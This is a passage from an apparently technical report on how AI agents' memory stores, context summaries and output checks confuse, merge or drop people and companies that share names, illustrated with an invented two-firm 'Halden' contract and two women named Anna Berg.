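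Unlike the work messages, ordinary conversation has no fixed list of attributes. LongMemEval, another common memory test, includes questions about facts that a user later updates. Deng and Sinchaisri used 32 of these to test whether a model would give the earlier and later statements of a fact the same key. At best, a model did so for two of the 32. One model produced 1,025 different keys for 1,198 messages. When that model was shown the existing keys, it matched two pairs instead of none, but the share of keys that joined messages from unrelated questions rose from 4.2 to 29.4 per cent.

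Thirty-two questions are too few to rank the methods, but the failure to reuse keys is clear. LongMemEval is therefore useful for testing whether a store recognises an update to the same attribute. It is much less useful for testing how a store handles namesakes, because none of these questions requires it to separate two people with the same name.

### Finding the step that failed

Garg and colleagues grade how a store writes facts separately from how it retrieves them, which helps a buyer who finds a bad answer decide which step to change. Their Persona-Retrieval task has 100 essays about invented people with unusual habits, such as Yuki Tanaka, who can't eat shellfish. Each essay has three questions. Just over half of these questions name someone other than the essay's subject, as in "Does Noah Brooks eat shellfish?", and the model should say it has no information about him.

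For each question, a judging model goes through four checks and stops at the first failure:

1. Storage: are the person and the details in the store in any form?
2. Summary: did the name and the distinctive details survive?
3. Retrieval: did the store return them for this question?
4. Answer: did the model use them correctly or, for a question about someone else, decline to answer?

In a sample that people also labelled, the judge classified 98.4 per cent of the errors correctly. The checks distinguish between failures that look the same to a user.

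Garg and colleagues tested four stores. On this task, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem failed mostly at the summary check because they compressed the long essays too much. Mem0 failed mostly at the storage check because its model made too few additions to cover a whole essay. Keeping more text generally improved results, but using a stronger model inside the store generally didn't and sometimes made them worse.

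All four stores did well on the questions about a different person. But when a store returned more facts, the answering model sometimes wrote that it didn't remember the person and then answered with someone else's habits. This is a milder form of the danger in the unanswerable requests above.

These good results don't show that the stores can separate namesakes. The 100 essays use only 30 names, so at least 71 essays share a name with another. This overlap could have tested conflation well, but the judge is instructed to accept several people under one name and not to report merged identities, as long as the essay's details are still recoverable. A store that put three different Yuki Tanakas into one entry could pass the first two checks.

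### One identifier for two people in a room

Identifiers don't help if the store gives two people the same one. *ICM-Bench* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 839 artificial video clips of a year in the lives of six adults to test memory for people. One system it examines, M3-Agent, detects faces and voices, links those that seem to belong to the same person, and gives each person an identifier.

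In one clip, two people at a desk discuss a software fault. M3-Agent detected two faces and three pieces of speech, but linked all three to character_0. Its written memory has character_0 and character_0 working at a desk, and character_0 telling character_0 that the fault is fixed. It also records that character_0's name is Sarah. In one run, when the agent looked up Li Ming, the album's main character, most of the records also listed him as character_0, and one listed him as character_17.

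A program could detect this kind of conflation by flagging any scene in which one identifier appears as two participants, since one person can't be both. The Halden agent could use a similar rule for documents, because a letter from Anna Berg to Anna Berg almost certainly involves both women. M3-Agent also kept a separate record of each voice, so someone could correct the links but would have to regenerate the written memory from the clip.

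Ren and colleagues switched off parts of M3-Agent and measured its accuracy on their own test and on an existing one, M3-Bench. An ordinary memory test wouldn't have shown how much the identity links matter.

| Version of M3-Agent | M3-Bench | ICM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52.5 | 45.4 |
| No links between faces and voices | 53.0 | 42.9 |
| No face processing | 55.3 | 41.0 |

On M3-Bench, the system did slightly better without the components that identify people, probably because many questions can be answered from the dialogue or from a single event. On ICM-Bench, it did worse without them. The differences are only a few points, but they suggest the links help overall despite mistakes like the one at the desk.

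The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro reading plain descriptions of the clips in order, answered 74.0 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with 93.8 per cent for people. On questions about someone's habits or role over the whole year, it scored 60.3 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for people. These questions require many small observations of the same person, so both splits and conflations would lower the score. Ren and colleagues' examples also include other failures, such as retrieving receipts when the answer was postcards.

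### Facts that depend on each other

A memory store can record everyone's identity correctly and still lead an agent to the wrong person. *MEME* (2026) tests what happens when several connected facts change. It uses "entity" for any item whose value can change, such as a person's medication, so its results are about attributes rather than people who share a name.

In the Cascade task, the user states a rule early on, for example that a diagnosis of high blood pressure would mean switching to a certain medication. When the user later reports the diagnosis, the store should supply the new medication. In the Absence task, the diagnosis changes but no rule gives a replacement, so the right answer is that the medication is now uncertain.

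Six memory systems, all using the small model GPT-4.1-mini, averaged 62 per cent on repeating a single fact exactly, but only 3 per cent on the Cascade task and 2 per cent on the Absence task. The tasks are solvable, since Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 91 per cent across the benchmark's six tasks when given only the relevant facts. Most of the memory systems had saved both the rule and the change, but either didn't retrieve the change or didn't use it.

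In one episode about a software project, all six systems named Hyunwoo Nam when the correct answer had become James Lee. The Halden file could easily contain a similar case. Suppose the first session records that a deputy signs whenever the director, Anna Berg, is on leave, and the fourth records that she is on leave. An agent that retrieves only "Anna Berg signs amendments" will write to the correct Anna Berg, even though the deputy should sign.

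One arrangement did better, though it didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 kept a single text file and recorded the new consequence as soon as it read about the change, so a later search could find it directly. This cost about 23 times as much as the basic version. In a contract review, the expense may be justified for a few important facts, such as who can sign.

*MEME* also gives credit for forgetting a deleted fact only if the system could recall it before the deletion, since a system that never learned the fact would otherwise pass. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reuses *MEME*'s episodes but bases its scores on the answers after the change, so its figures may not be comparable with *MEME*'s.

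### Designing a store whose mistakes can be undone

No store described here avoids identity errors completely, so it matters how easily someone can find and reverse one. A useful record of the price call might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact | F212 |
| Person | P1 (probable) |
| Attribute | price call |
| Value | Thursday at 10 |
| Source | session 2, buyer's message: "Anna has moved our price call to Thursday at 10" |
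| Replaces | F187, Tuesday |

The person field contains an identifier such as P1, and the name belongs in the entry for that identifier. The store can then hold two people called Anna Berg without merging them. The Johns in LoCoMo could not be told apart because their name was used as the identifier.

The source field makes the decision checkable. If the buyer later explains that the message was about the auditor, anyone can read the original wording and see that it never specified which Anna. Storing the sentence takes little space and protects against the over-compression that Garg and colleagues found, because the details remain available even if the summary loses them. Facts the agent infers also need a source, such as the rule and the event behind a change of signatory.

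The last field makes the update reversible. The operator can move F212 to P2 and reactivate F187, which returns the director's call to Tuesday. If the store had overwritten "Tuesday", nobody could restore it without finding the original message. A store can merge whole entries the same way. It keeps C1 and a later entry for "the Supplier" separate and adds a dated link that records them as the same company, with the reason. Removing the link undoes the merge, but the agent must also rewrite any summary based on the combined facts.

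A store that keeps old values needs a separate procedure for requests to delete personal data. Retiring a fact from search isn't enough, because the fact and its links are still stored. The procedure must remove the fact and everything derived from it. Deng and Sinchaisri point out that their own store doesn't carry out complete deletion.

The store also has to be able to return nothing. Deng and Sinchaisri's successful check needed a list of attributes. Open conversation doesn't provide one, but a contract review can, because its important attributes are things like price, notice period, penalty, signatory and contact details. If the buyer asks for the auditor's number and the store has only the director's, the agent can then reply that it has no number for the auditor. If the buyer asks just for "Anna's number", the agent should ask which Anna the buyer means.

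## What happens to names in summaries and handoffs

A memory store keeps facts as separate records that an agent can look up one at a time, whereas in compaction a model rewrites most of the agent's context as a short text, and the agent continues from that text. Whether it can still tell the two Haldens apart may depend on one or two words that the model kept or dropped.

### How an agent compacts its context

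*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic design that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and most other popular coding agents share. Compaction typically starts when the context fills a set share of the window, such as 95 per cent. Models reason less well over very long inputs, which is a reason to start sooner. After compaction, the agent keeps the full transcript on disk but no longer sends it to the model.

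Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, give the full instructions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In their experiments it compacts as follows:

1. The program sets aside the user's first message and the most recent exchange, which stay in the context word for word.
2. It gives everything in between to a model, together with any earlier summary.
3. The model writes a new summary under five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending requests from the user, and exact identifiers.
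4. Ordinary code checks that the headings and the recent identifiers are there. If they aren't, the model tries once more, and if that also fails, the program leaves the history as it was.

From the second compaction on, the instructions tell the model to "re-distill" the old summary and remove stale or duplicate details. Each later summary is therefore partly a summary of a summary. Tirmazi and colleagues found this in all six agents they checked.

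Pi, another open-source coding agent, uses different headings: goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026, *Wait...what was I doing?*). Neither OpenClaw nor Pi has a heading for the people and firms involved. Min and Chen found requests for decisions or next steps in 21 of the 29 compaction prompts they collected from official sources. They left out Claude Code's prompt because Anthropic doesn't publish it.

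The emphasis on next steps matters because agents act on them. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs on simulated app tasks back to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Nothing in the app's output supported 22 of those entries. In the Halden review, a vague "the supplier" in a list of background facts may do no harm, but "Claim the late penalty from the supplier" will probably lead the agent to send a letter, possibly to the wrong company.

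### A summary written before the next question

The model has to write the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need next. Tirmazi and colleagues treat this as a game in which a program writes a message of limited length, an opponent then picks a question, and a model has to answer it from the message alone.

The core argument is a counting one. A summary of b bits can take at most 2^b forms. If the file could have come in more than 2^b versions, all differing in who owes what, at least two of them must produce the same summary. An agent that works from the summary will give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Tirmazi and colleagues extend this to summaries that may sometimes be wrong. They prove that the shortest adequate summary is as long as the shortest message one person could send to another when only the receiver knows the question.

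A summary therefore can't keep every distinction, but that limit doesn't explain why it would lose the difference between two firms. Suppose a file has 500 obligations, each owed by either C1 or C2. There are 2^500 ways to assign them, so recording which firm owes what takes at least 500 bits, or 63 bytes, which is about one line of text. Ordinary prose needs more room because it also has to describe the obligations, but the names are among the things that take the least space, so dropping them is usually a poor choice.

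Deployed compaction seems to use its space badly. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers were wrong almost as often as random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, which is a compact table of bits that programmers use for this kind of question, made far fewer mistakes. The test is harsh, since nobody would choose prose to store such a list, but it shows that telling a model what a summary is for doesn't guarantee that the summary will serve that purpose.

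### Two firms become "the supplier"

In this invented example, the agent compacts its notes on the Halden file twice.

| Stage | What the agent has to work from |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | Halden Metals AS delivers 400 tonnes a year; its director, Anna Berg, signed. Halden Metals Trading Ltd must give 90 days' notice and pays a 2 per cent penalty for late delivery; the auditor, Anna Berg, is checking its invoices. |
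| First summary | Halden: 400 tonnes a year, signed by Anna Berg. Halden Trading: 90 days' notice, 2 per cent late penalty, invoices with Anna Berg. |
| Second summary | The supplier delivers 400 tonnes a year, with 90 days' notice and a 2 per cent penalty for late delivery. Anna Berg has signed and is checking the invoices. |

The first summary keeps the two firms separate but drops "director" and "auditor", so a reader can no longer tell the two women apart. The second summary also merges the firms. An instruction to remove duplicates could easily encourage this, since "Halden" and "Halden Trading" look like two names for one company.

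The result is both a genericization and a conflation, because "the supplier" no longer identifies a firm and is now attached to the terms of two contracts. The contract with Halden Metals AS defines that company as "the Supplier", so a later session will probably take the phrase to mean C1. It may then claim a penalty from the Norwegian company, which never agreed to one. Nobody who had only the second summary could discover the mistake, because the summary appears to describe an ordinary contract with one company.

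### Summaries of summaries

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures how much agents lose when each one inherits only a short note. The test uses 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Models nearly always reach the goal if they read a 300-character statement of the rules, but rarely do without it.

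An experiment compared a single agent that played a game eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played once each, every agent leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. The starting position changed every time, so a list of moves was useless and the note had to explain the rules. All six models learned less in the chain. The loss ranged from 19 per cent of what the single agent had learned for GPT-6 Astra to 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. For most of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt.

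Additional versions of the chain show where the loss comes from. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four attempts on the ten games where it lost most.

| Version | What the next agent receives | What the note's writer can read | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | a 300-character note | the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| Notes written from the record | a 300-character note | the record of every attempt | 3.47 |
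| Full record passed on | the record of every attempt | (no note) | 4.29 |
| Single agent | its own whole history | (no note) | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record does as well as the agent that played all the games, so changing agents does not itself lower the score. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowers it by about 0.8 points. Having each writer work from the previous note rather than from the full record lowers it by another 1.82 points, 70 per cent of the total loss. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 82 per cent. These results come from games chosen because they had the largest losses, but across all 56 games, writing from the record still regained 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost. It helped GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, less. Terra regained 40 per cent of its loss on its ten worst games, and it lost as much from condensing the record into one note as from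 the repeated rewriting.

Changing the writers' instructions barely helped. In one prompt, Liu asked them to revise the inherited note instead of starting afresh. In another, he asked them to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what was still open. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 with the first prompt and 1.57 with the second, compared with 1.65 with the plain one. Longer notes helped more, and the ordinary chain scored 3.83 with notes of 1,500 characters.

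These notes contained rules that the agents had to infer, and an agent may need several attempts to see a rule. A name like "Halden Metals Trading Ltd" is printed on the contract, so an agent can copy it. The size of Liu's loss is therefore weak evidence of how often a chain of notes would lose a firm's name, and if anything, names should survive better than rules.

The remedy is more likely to carry over. If one note has only "the supplier", the writer of the next note can't restore the firm's name without the record. Liu also followed individual facts from note to note. In the chains of the two strongest models, a correct fact was still correct in the next note almost nine times out of ten, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only about 15 per cent of the time. Writers corrected a wrong statement in 16 to 20 per cent of cases and repeated it in about half or more. If the same is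 true of names, the first summary after the agent reads the contracts matters most, and a false merge in it will usually remain in later notes.

### Drift between cooperating agents

Agents working on a task together also pass each other notes, often several times within a few minutes. Lin and colleagues had annotators classify the errors in messages from 824 execution logs. Agreement between the annotators was high (kappa = 0.84).

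| Type of error | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | a wrong value or format that later agents reuse | 36.8% |
| Data gap | a missing detail | 29.1% |
| Referential drift | a word or symbol that no longer means the same thing to both agents | 27.3% |
| Capability gap | a task for which the agent isn't suited | 6.8% |

Referential drift has the same mechanism as reference drift but is narrower, because reference drift also covers a single reader over a long text. Lin and colleagues tested their remedy on school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, where the confused "entities" are mostly quantities and variables. A share of 27.3 per cent therefore doesn't mean that agents confused people in a quarter of their errors. On those benchmarks, referential drift made up 20.7 per cent of the errors.

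The remedy, AgentAsk, is a small model that checks each message before it reaches the next agent and can send one short question to either side. In the puzzle about a two-round egg hunt, the original message subtracted 20 from Emma's first round, which would have led to an answer of 200 eggs. AgentAsk sent a question about whether "20 less" compared Tank's second round with Tank's first. The agent then wrote out T₁, T₂, E₁ and E₂ in full and got the right answer, 220.

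With AgentAsk, four multi-agent systems improved by 3.3 to 3.5 points on average over five benchmarks. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, the gain was 4.4 to 4.7 points, at a considerably higher cost. Drift was harder to repair than missing information. AgentAsk stopped after one question in 58.3 per cent of cases of drift, compared with 82.5 per cent of cases of missing information, though stopping doesn't prove that both agents then meant the same thing. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model, and stronger ones may drift less.

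When two agents run side by side, the second can ask the first, "Which Anna?" An agent that starts a new session from a note usually has nobody to ask except the buyer, so the agent writing the note would have to ask that question before closing its session.

### Lost facts and invented details

If a summary no longer contains a fact, the best outcome is that the agent says so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in a test by Zahn and Chana (2026), reported in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They gave it 2,000 invented facts about how strongly certain drugs bind to certain targets, had it compress them 36.7-fold, and asked about 20 of them. It answered 40 per cent correctly from the summary and reported the other 60 per cent as missing. The summary caused the loss, since without compaction the same model almost always found single facts in lists of up to 7,000. It also made no mistakes on a separate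 list of 1,000 very similar facts, some of which differed only in the name of a mutation.

The 40 per cent is probably too high. If it held for the whole list, the summary would contain some 800 facts in about 3,000 characters. That leaves fewer than four characters for each fact, which is barely enough for a number such as 47.3 and not enough to record which drug it belongs to. In another of their tests, the same model recalled nothing at five-fold compression or more. The absence of wrong answers is also uncertain because it is based on only 12 lost facts from a single run. The true rate of wrong answers about such facts could still be as high as one in five.

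Zahn and Chana found less reassuring results when they compacted instructions. They scattered 20 project decisions through a long conversation and summarised it three times. The model kept 91 per cent of the decisions after one round, 62 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three. It didn't report the missing ones and continued with ordinary defaults. The lost items included the contact person's name. A direct question about a drug reveals that information is missing, but an agent that has forgotten whom to contact may never check.

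Notes can also gain details that were not in the source. Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026), in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction*, had five open models turn English messages into notes in another language and then deleted the messages. Many languages require details that English leaves out. A Spanish writer who reports that Taylor Lin was exhausted has to choose between "agotado" for a man and "agotada" for a woman. In Mandarin, the usual words for "brother" mean either an older or a younger one. When the message didn't give the required detail, the models still chose one form in 52.5 per cent of the notes.

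A later agent then can't tell whether the detail came from the user or from the grammar. The models that read the notes mostly ignored it out of caution, so they also lost details the user had given. Their recall of stated details fell from 90 per cent when they had the original message to 34 per cent when they didn't.

The most telling result for identity is a direct measurement of genericization in words for relatives. Mandarin has separate words for a paternal and a maternal grandmother. When a message specified a relative on the father's side, the notes used a generic word in 132 of 180 cases. Without the source, readers recovered the right relative from only seven of those 132 notes.

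Zahn and Chana's result and this one are more consistent than they first appear, because in both studies models mostly avoided guessing when they could leave a detail open. Miao and colleagues' readers could answer "not stated", and about 90 per cent of the details they asserted were correct. When the same models wrote a free handover email, this fell to 62 per cent. The writers guessed where the grammar forced a choice, but hardly at all in Japanese, where honorifics that mark seniority are optional. In the Halden review, the risky places are therefore those that must be filled in, such as the address line of a letter or a "Supplier" field in a form.

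### Remedies and their measured effects

The table shows what these studies measured. None of them measured how much a remedy reduces conflations, splits or substitutions of people and firms in summaries. Ranges in the table cover several models or systems.

| Remedy | What the test measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate section for exact identifiers | no comparison | – | – |
| Removing entries that have no source | tasks solved in all of three runs | 55–75% | 63–77% |
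| Marking details the source left open | F1 on questions about those details | 32–67 | 59–92 |
| Writing each note from the record | score out of 5 on ten hard games | 1.65 | 3.47 |
| Keeping facts in a separate store | correct answers to 20 questions | 40% | 100% |
| Evicting by type, with a searchable record | runs that kept to an earlier plan | – | about twice as many |

**Exact identifiers.** OpenClaw's instructions for this section of a summary list IDs, web addresses, file paths, ports, hashes, dates and times. A company registration number would probably qualify, but company names such as "Halden Metals AS" aren't listed. Min and Chen found a source for about 97 per cent of the entries in this section, so the model rarely makes identifiers up, but that figure doesn't measure how many it leaves out. To limit omissions, the program itself adds as many as 12 missing identifiers from the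 last ten messages it summarised.

The bigger weakness is that the identifiers have their own section. C2's registration number can be at the bottom of the summary while the entry under "Decisions" has only "the supplier". The automatic check passes because the number is there, but nothing connects the number to the penalty. Each identifier needs to be next to the fact it belongs to.

OpenClaw has a better rule for people who write to the agent. Each message can carry a sender's ID, and under the instructions the ID determines who the sender is, while the name is only a label. Two colleagues called Anna Berg could therefore both direct the agent in the same chat without being confused in the summary. The rule doesn't help with people who appear only in the documents.

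Min and Chen had a separate model check each entry in a new summary against the tool outputs and the previous summary, and their program deleted entries with no source in either. This helped most on hard tasks and those that involved several applications. When the model that wrote the summary also checked it, the results were worse than with no check in three of the four settings.

This check has a serious gap for names. The judge decides whether an entry contains information from the source, such as a value or a name. "Halden Metals AS pays a 2 per cent late penalty" contains a real name and a real percentage, so it could easily pass even though the penalty belongs to the other firm. "A supplier must give 90 days' notice" could also pass, and a method that only deletes entries can't restore the missing name. Min and Chen found that entries with a source were correct only slightly more often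 than those without one (92.2 against 90.6 per cent). A useful check for the Halden file would test whether the source assigns the obligation to the company named in the entry.

Miao and colleagues told the writers to use a double form such as "agotado/a" whenever the message didn't show which form was correct, and told the readers to treat a single form as a stated fact. Both instructions were necessary. When the readers didn't know about the convention, the largest model's score on questions fell from 91.5 to 53.7. A further check before deletion compared how strongly the original message supported each form. It helped the smallest model a good deal but did very little for the others, which already followed the rule.

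The idea would suit ambiguous company names. If a letter mentions only "Halden", the note could use "Halden (C1 or C2)", and a single identifier would mean that the source made clear which company it was. None of these studies tested this with names. A model might overuse the two-identifier form, as some of the writers did when they had no examples.

**Keeping the record.** Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the context and showing it to whoever writes the next summary. Tirmazi and colleagues explain why most agents don't do this. They calculate that with Claude Fable 5, reading 800,000 tokens of history costs $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary costs another $5 and takes about 26 minutes.

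Their calculation assumes a fresh summary for every question. An agent that reread the record only when it had to compact would pay far less often, and most summaries are much shorter. OpenClaw limits its summaries to 16,000 characters, about 4,000 tokens. At the same prices and speed, writing a summary of that length would take about a minute and add about 20 cents to the $8 for reading. That is a small expense in a contract review where a mistake could send a claim to the wrong company. A record longer than the model's context window is a harder problem, because the model can read only parts of it at a time.

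The agent can also search the full record. According to Woolford and Suzuki, Claude Code adds a message after compaction that warns that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. The transcript helps only if the agent realises that something is missing and knows what to search for. An agent with only "the supplier" in its summary has lost the supplier's name, which is the best search term. A search for "supplier" will probably find the contract with C1, which uses that word, but may miss the other one. Even a very short summary should therefore keep full names, so that the agent can use them to find what the summary left out.

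Zahn and Chana take the facts out of the prose and store each one under a key made from its subject and the type of fact. Every lookup in their main test succeeded, but each drug in that test had its own code. If the key were made from "Anna Berg" and "telephone number", the director and the auditor with that name would share one record. Memory stores that use names as identifiers have the same fault.

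**Structured eviction** uses a program instead of a model to shorten the context, removing some types of content and keeping others. Woolford and Suzuki's method for Pi keeps every user message and everything the agent wrote to the user, word for word and in order. It reduces each tool call to one line and removes tool outputs and the agent's private reasoning, but the agent can still search for both.

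They tested it on one real programming session where an agent had found the right solution, then abandoned it after compaction. They restarted the session from that point 35 times with each method. With their method, the agent kept to its solution about twice as often as with Pi's ordinary summary or with a rival program that also removes content by type. The rival program also has a search tool, so a searchable record wasn't enough by itself. The evidence comes mainly from this one session, which they chose because the agent had gone wrong in it, and they were testing their own method.

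Whether a name survives depends on where it appears. If the buyer or the agent has written "Halden Metals Trading Ltd" in the conversation, the name survives exactly. But a contract that the agent opened with a tool is tool output, so the name of a guarantor who appears only in its signature block is lost. The agent could reduce this risk by listing each contract's parties and their identifiers in the conversation as soon as it has read the contract.

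### A handoff note for the Halden file

The simplest precaution uses a part of the context that compaction leaves alone. OpenClaw keeps the first message word for word, so the buyer can put the registry there. The four entities take fewer than 150 characters:

> C1 Halden Metals AS, Norwegian company; C2 Halden Metals Trading Ltd, British company; P1 Anna Berg, director of C1; P2 Anna Berg, auditor.

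A new session doesn't include that message automatically, so the program that starts the session has to add it again. The agent can then use the identifiers in every summary and note. "Waiting for Anna's signature, then close the Halden file" becomes "Waiting for P1 (Anna Berg, director) to sign the amendment with C1 (Halden Metals AS), then close the C1 file. C2's file stays open." Keeping the names beside the identifiers lets a person read the note and notice a slip such as "P2 (Anna Berg, director)".

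Ordinary code can enforce much of this before the program deletes the old context. It can reject a summary in which "Halden", "Berg" or "the supplier" appears without an identifier beside it, and have the model try again with the record in its context. This check would catch both "the supplier" and the unspecified Anna Berg in the example above, but not a note that consistently has P2 and "auditor" where the director belongs, because every part of that note matches the registry. Catching that error, which would send the amendment to the wrong woman, requires comparing the note with the contract.

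## Why output checks miss identity errors, and checks that catch them

Teams that rely on language models usually run an automatic check that compares the finished text with its source, or with a reference version known to be right, and returns a score or verdict. The common checks have no step for working out which person or company a sentence is about. The table shows how they handle the four identity errors, where "misses" means the error changes the result little or not at all.

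| Check | Conflation | Split | Substitution | Genericization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a reference | misses | misses | misses | mostly misses |
| Similarity of meaning | misses | misses | misses | mostly misses |
| Every name occurs in the source | misses | misses | misses if the source has both names | misses |
| Entailment | misses if the two share a name | misses | should catch, often doesn't | misses |
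| Fact-checking claim by claim | misses if the two share a name | misses | catches if the names differ | misses |
| Language model as judge | sometimes catches | sometimes catches | sometimes catches | misses unless told to look |

### Two exchanged names

Here is an invented summary of a dispute between two companies. It is exactly 100 words long and uses each company's name twice.

> The dispute began in March, when a shipment of 400 tonnes reached the port nine days late. Under the contract, Halden owes a penalty of 2 per cent for each week of delay. In April, Brightwater sent an invoice for the full amount and asked for payment within 30 days. The two companies met in Oslo in May but did not agree on who had caused the delay. A surveyor found that the crane at the port had been out of order. By June, Halden had paid half of the penalty, and Brightwater agreed to wait for the other half.

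If a model writes the same summary with the names swapped, so that Brightwater owes the penalty and Halden sends the invoice, anyone who acts on it will ask the wrong company for money.

Word-overlap scores measure how much of a reference text's wording appears in a new text. Suppose the new text is identical to a 100-word reference except that four names have been exchanged. Both texts contain the same words, so single-word overlap is 1.0. The reference has 99 pairs of neighbouring words, and the exchange changes eight of them because each name belongs to two pairs, so word-pair overlap is 91/99, or 0.92. Other scores use the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. The 96 words other than the names form that sequence, which gives 0.96.

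A harmless rewording can score worse than the exchange. If the model keeps the names right but writes "disagreed about the cause of the delay" instead of "did not agree on who had caused the delay", word-pair overlap is also 0.92, and single-word overlap drops to 0.93. No threshold on these scores could accept the rewording and reject the exchange.

Similarity scores turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how close the two lists are. Here both versions have the same topic and the same words in nearly the same order, so their numbers will be close. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes the same difficulty with SummEdits, a benchmark where a small edit turns a correct summary into a false one. The edited summary can stay fluent and close in meaning to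 the original.

Checking that every name in the output appears in the source is a good way to catch an invented company. It can't catch an output that swaps two firms in a contract, because the contract mentions both. It also misses a vague reference such as "a supplier", which contains no name to look up.

### Sentences that follow from the source

An *entailment* check is more demanding. A model reads the source and a sentence from the summary, and decides whether the sentence must be true if the source is. In an example from *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), a model summarising an article about a former goalkeeper is about to write "Jeremy" where the article supports "Nicky". The paper's checker gives the text a low score as soon as the wrong name appears, and the program steers the model towards the right one.

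Such a check should in principle also reject "Brightwater owes a penalty", but results vary widely with the kind of error. Harary and colleagues tested MiniCheck, a strong checker for its size, on unfinished sentences. It reached an F1 of 72.9 on news summaries with a single planted edit, but only 33.3 on summaries with errors made by language models. Errors may be more common in one set than in the other, which affects F1, so harder errors may explain only part of the gap. The checker that Harary and colleagues trained on unfinished sentences scored 78.1 and 47.6 on the same two sets.

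Genericization passes even a perfect entailment check. If Halden Metals Trading Ltd is a supplier and objected to a new price, then a supplier objected to a new price:

Supplier(C2) and Objected(C2) ⟹ there is some x such that Supplier(x) and Objected(x)

The same step works for any name and any true description of its bearer, so a summary with no names could get a perfect score. Some developers also use entailment scores to choose between drafts or to reward a model in training. That could favour vague wording, because a vague sentence is harder to get wrong. Checking instead whether the source follows from the summary would expose the missing name, but it would also fail every summary that leaves anything out.

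A different problem arises when two people share a name. Suppose a source mentions two people named Anna Berg, a director and an auditor, and says that the auditor checked the invoices. If a summary introduces Anna Berg as the director and then says that Anna Berg checked the invoices, a checker that reads one sentence at a time will accept the second claim, because someone with that name did check them.

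Entailment checks are also less reliable on long texts. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of errors in summaries of novels, notes that the entailment-based programs SummaC and AlignScore often miss errors in long texts because they can read only short stretches. In a contract, the stretch a program reads may not include the page that defines "the Supplier".

### Facts that are true of different people

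Fact-checking programs often split a text into single claims and check each against a trusted source. FActScore, a widely used method, measures the share of claims the source supports. This approach assumes that a paragraph made of true claims is itself true.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed how the assumption fails. They had a Llama model write a biography of Dick Hanley from passages in Wikipedia, which has articles on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The model combined the swimmer's birth year with the football figure's death year, so a reader would think that one man had died in his thirties. FActScore gave the biography 100 per cent because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

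A citation check has the same weakness. Each sentence can cite a page that supports it even when the pages are about different people.

Their corrected score, D-FActScore, adds two steps. It first uses only the paragraph to group the claims a reader would take to be about one person. It then links each group to the person who fits it best and checks the whole group against that person's page.

- FActScore = claims supported by any page / all claims
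- D-FActScore = claims supported by the page of their own group's person / all claims

The sentence "Anna Berg, a director of Halden Metals AS, negotiated the price, signed the contract and checked the invoices" makes four claims, each true of one of the two women, so its FActScore is 4/4 = 1. A reader would assume all four are about the director, but her page supports only three, so its D-FActScore is 3/4 = 0.75.

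Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people in Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, the models received five short passages whose titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", could have helped tell the people apart. Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
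|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2, 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The old score ranked Llama above Tulu, but the corrected score ranked Tulu higher. Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which made each claim accurate but did not distinguish the people. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did hardly better than the small one in the automatic version of the test. These models are now very old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models mix people up, but the flaw in the score doesn't depend on the model.

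Prominence seemed to have little effect on which person a model chose. When a model wrote about only one of several possible people, it chose the one with the most page views in 45 to 55 per cent of cases. The passages covered 2.2 people on average, so picking at random would give a similar figure.

The automatic version, which used GPT-3.5 to group the claims, ranked the models in the same order as the annotators but underestimated the problem. For Llama, it measured a gap of 8.9 points between the two scores, while the annotators found a gap of 16.4.

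D-FActScore also weights all claims equally. A biography with 19 claims about the right person and one about a namesake's criminal conviction scores 0.95.

A split gets past claim-by-claim checks even more easily. If a table of suppliers lists one firm in two rows, as "Halden Metals AS" and as "the Supplier", every claim in the table can still be true. The error is the extra row, which checking each claim separately won't reveal.

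### A musician and a man with the same last name

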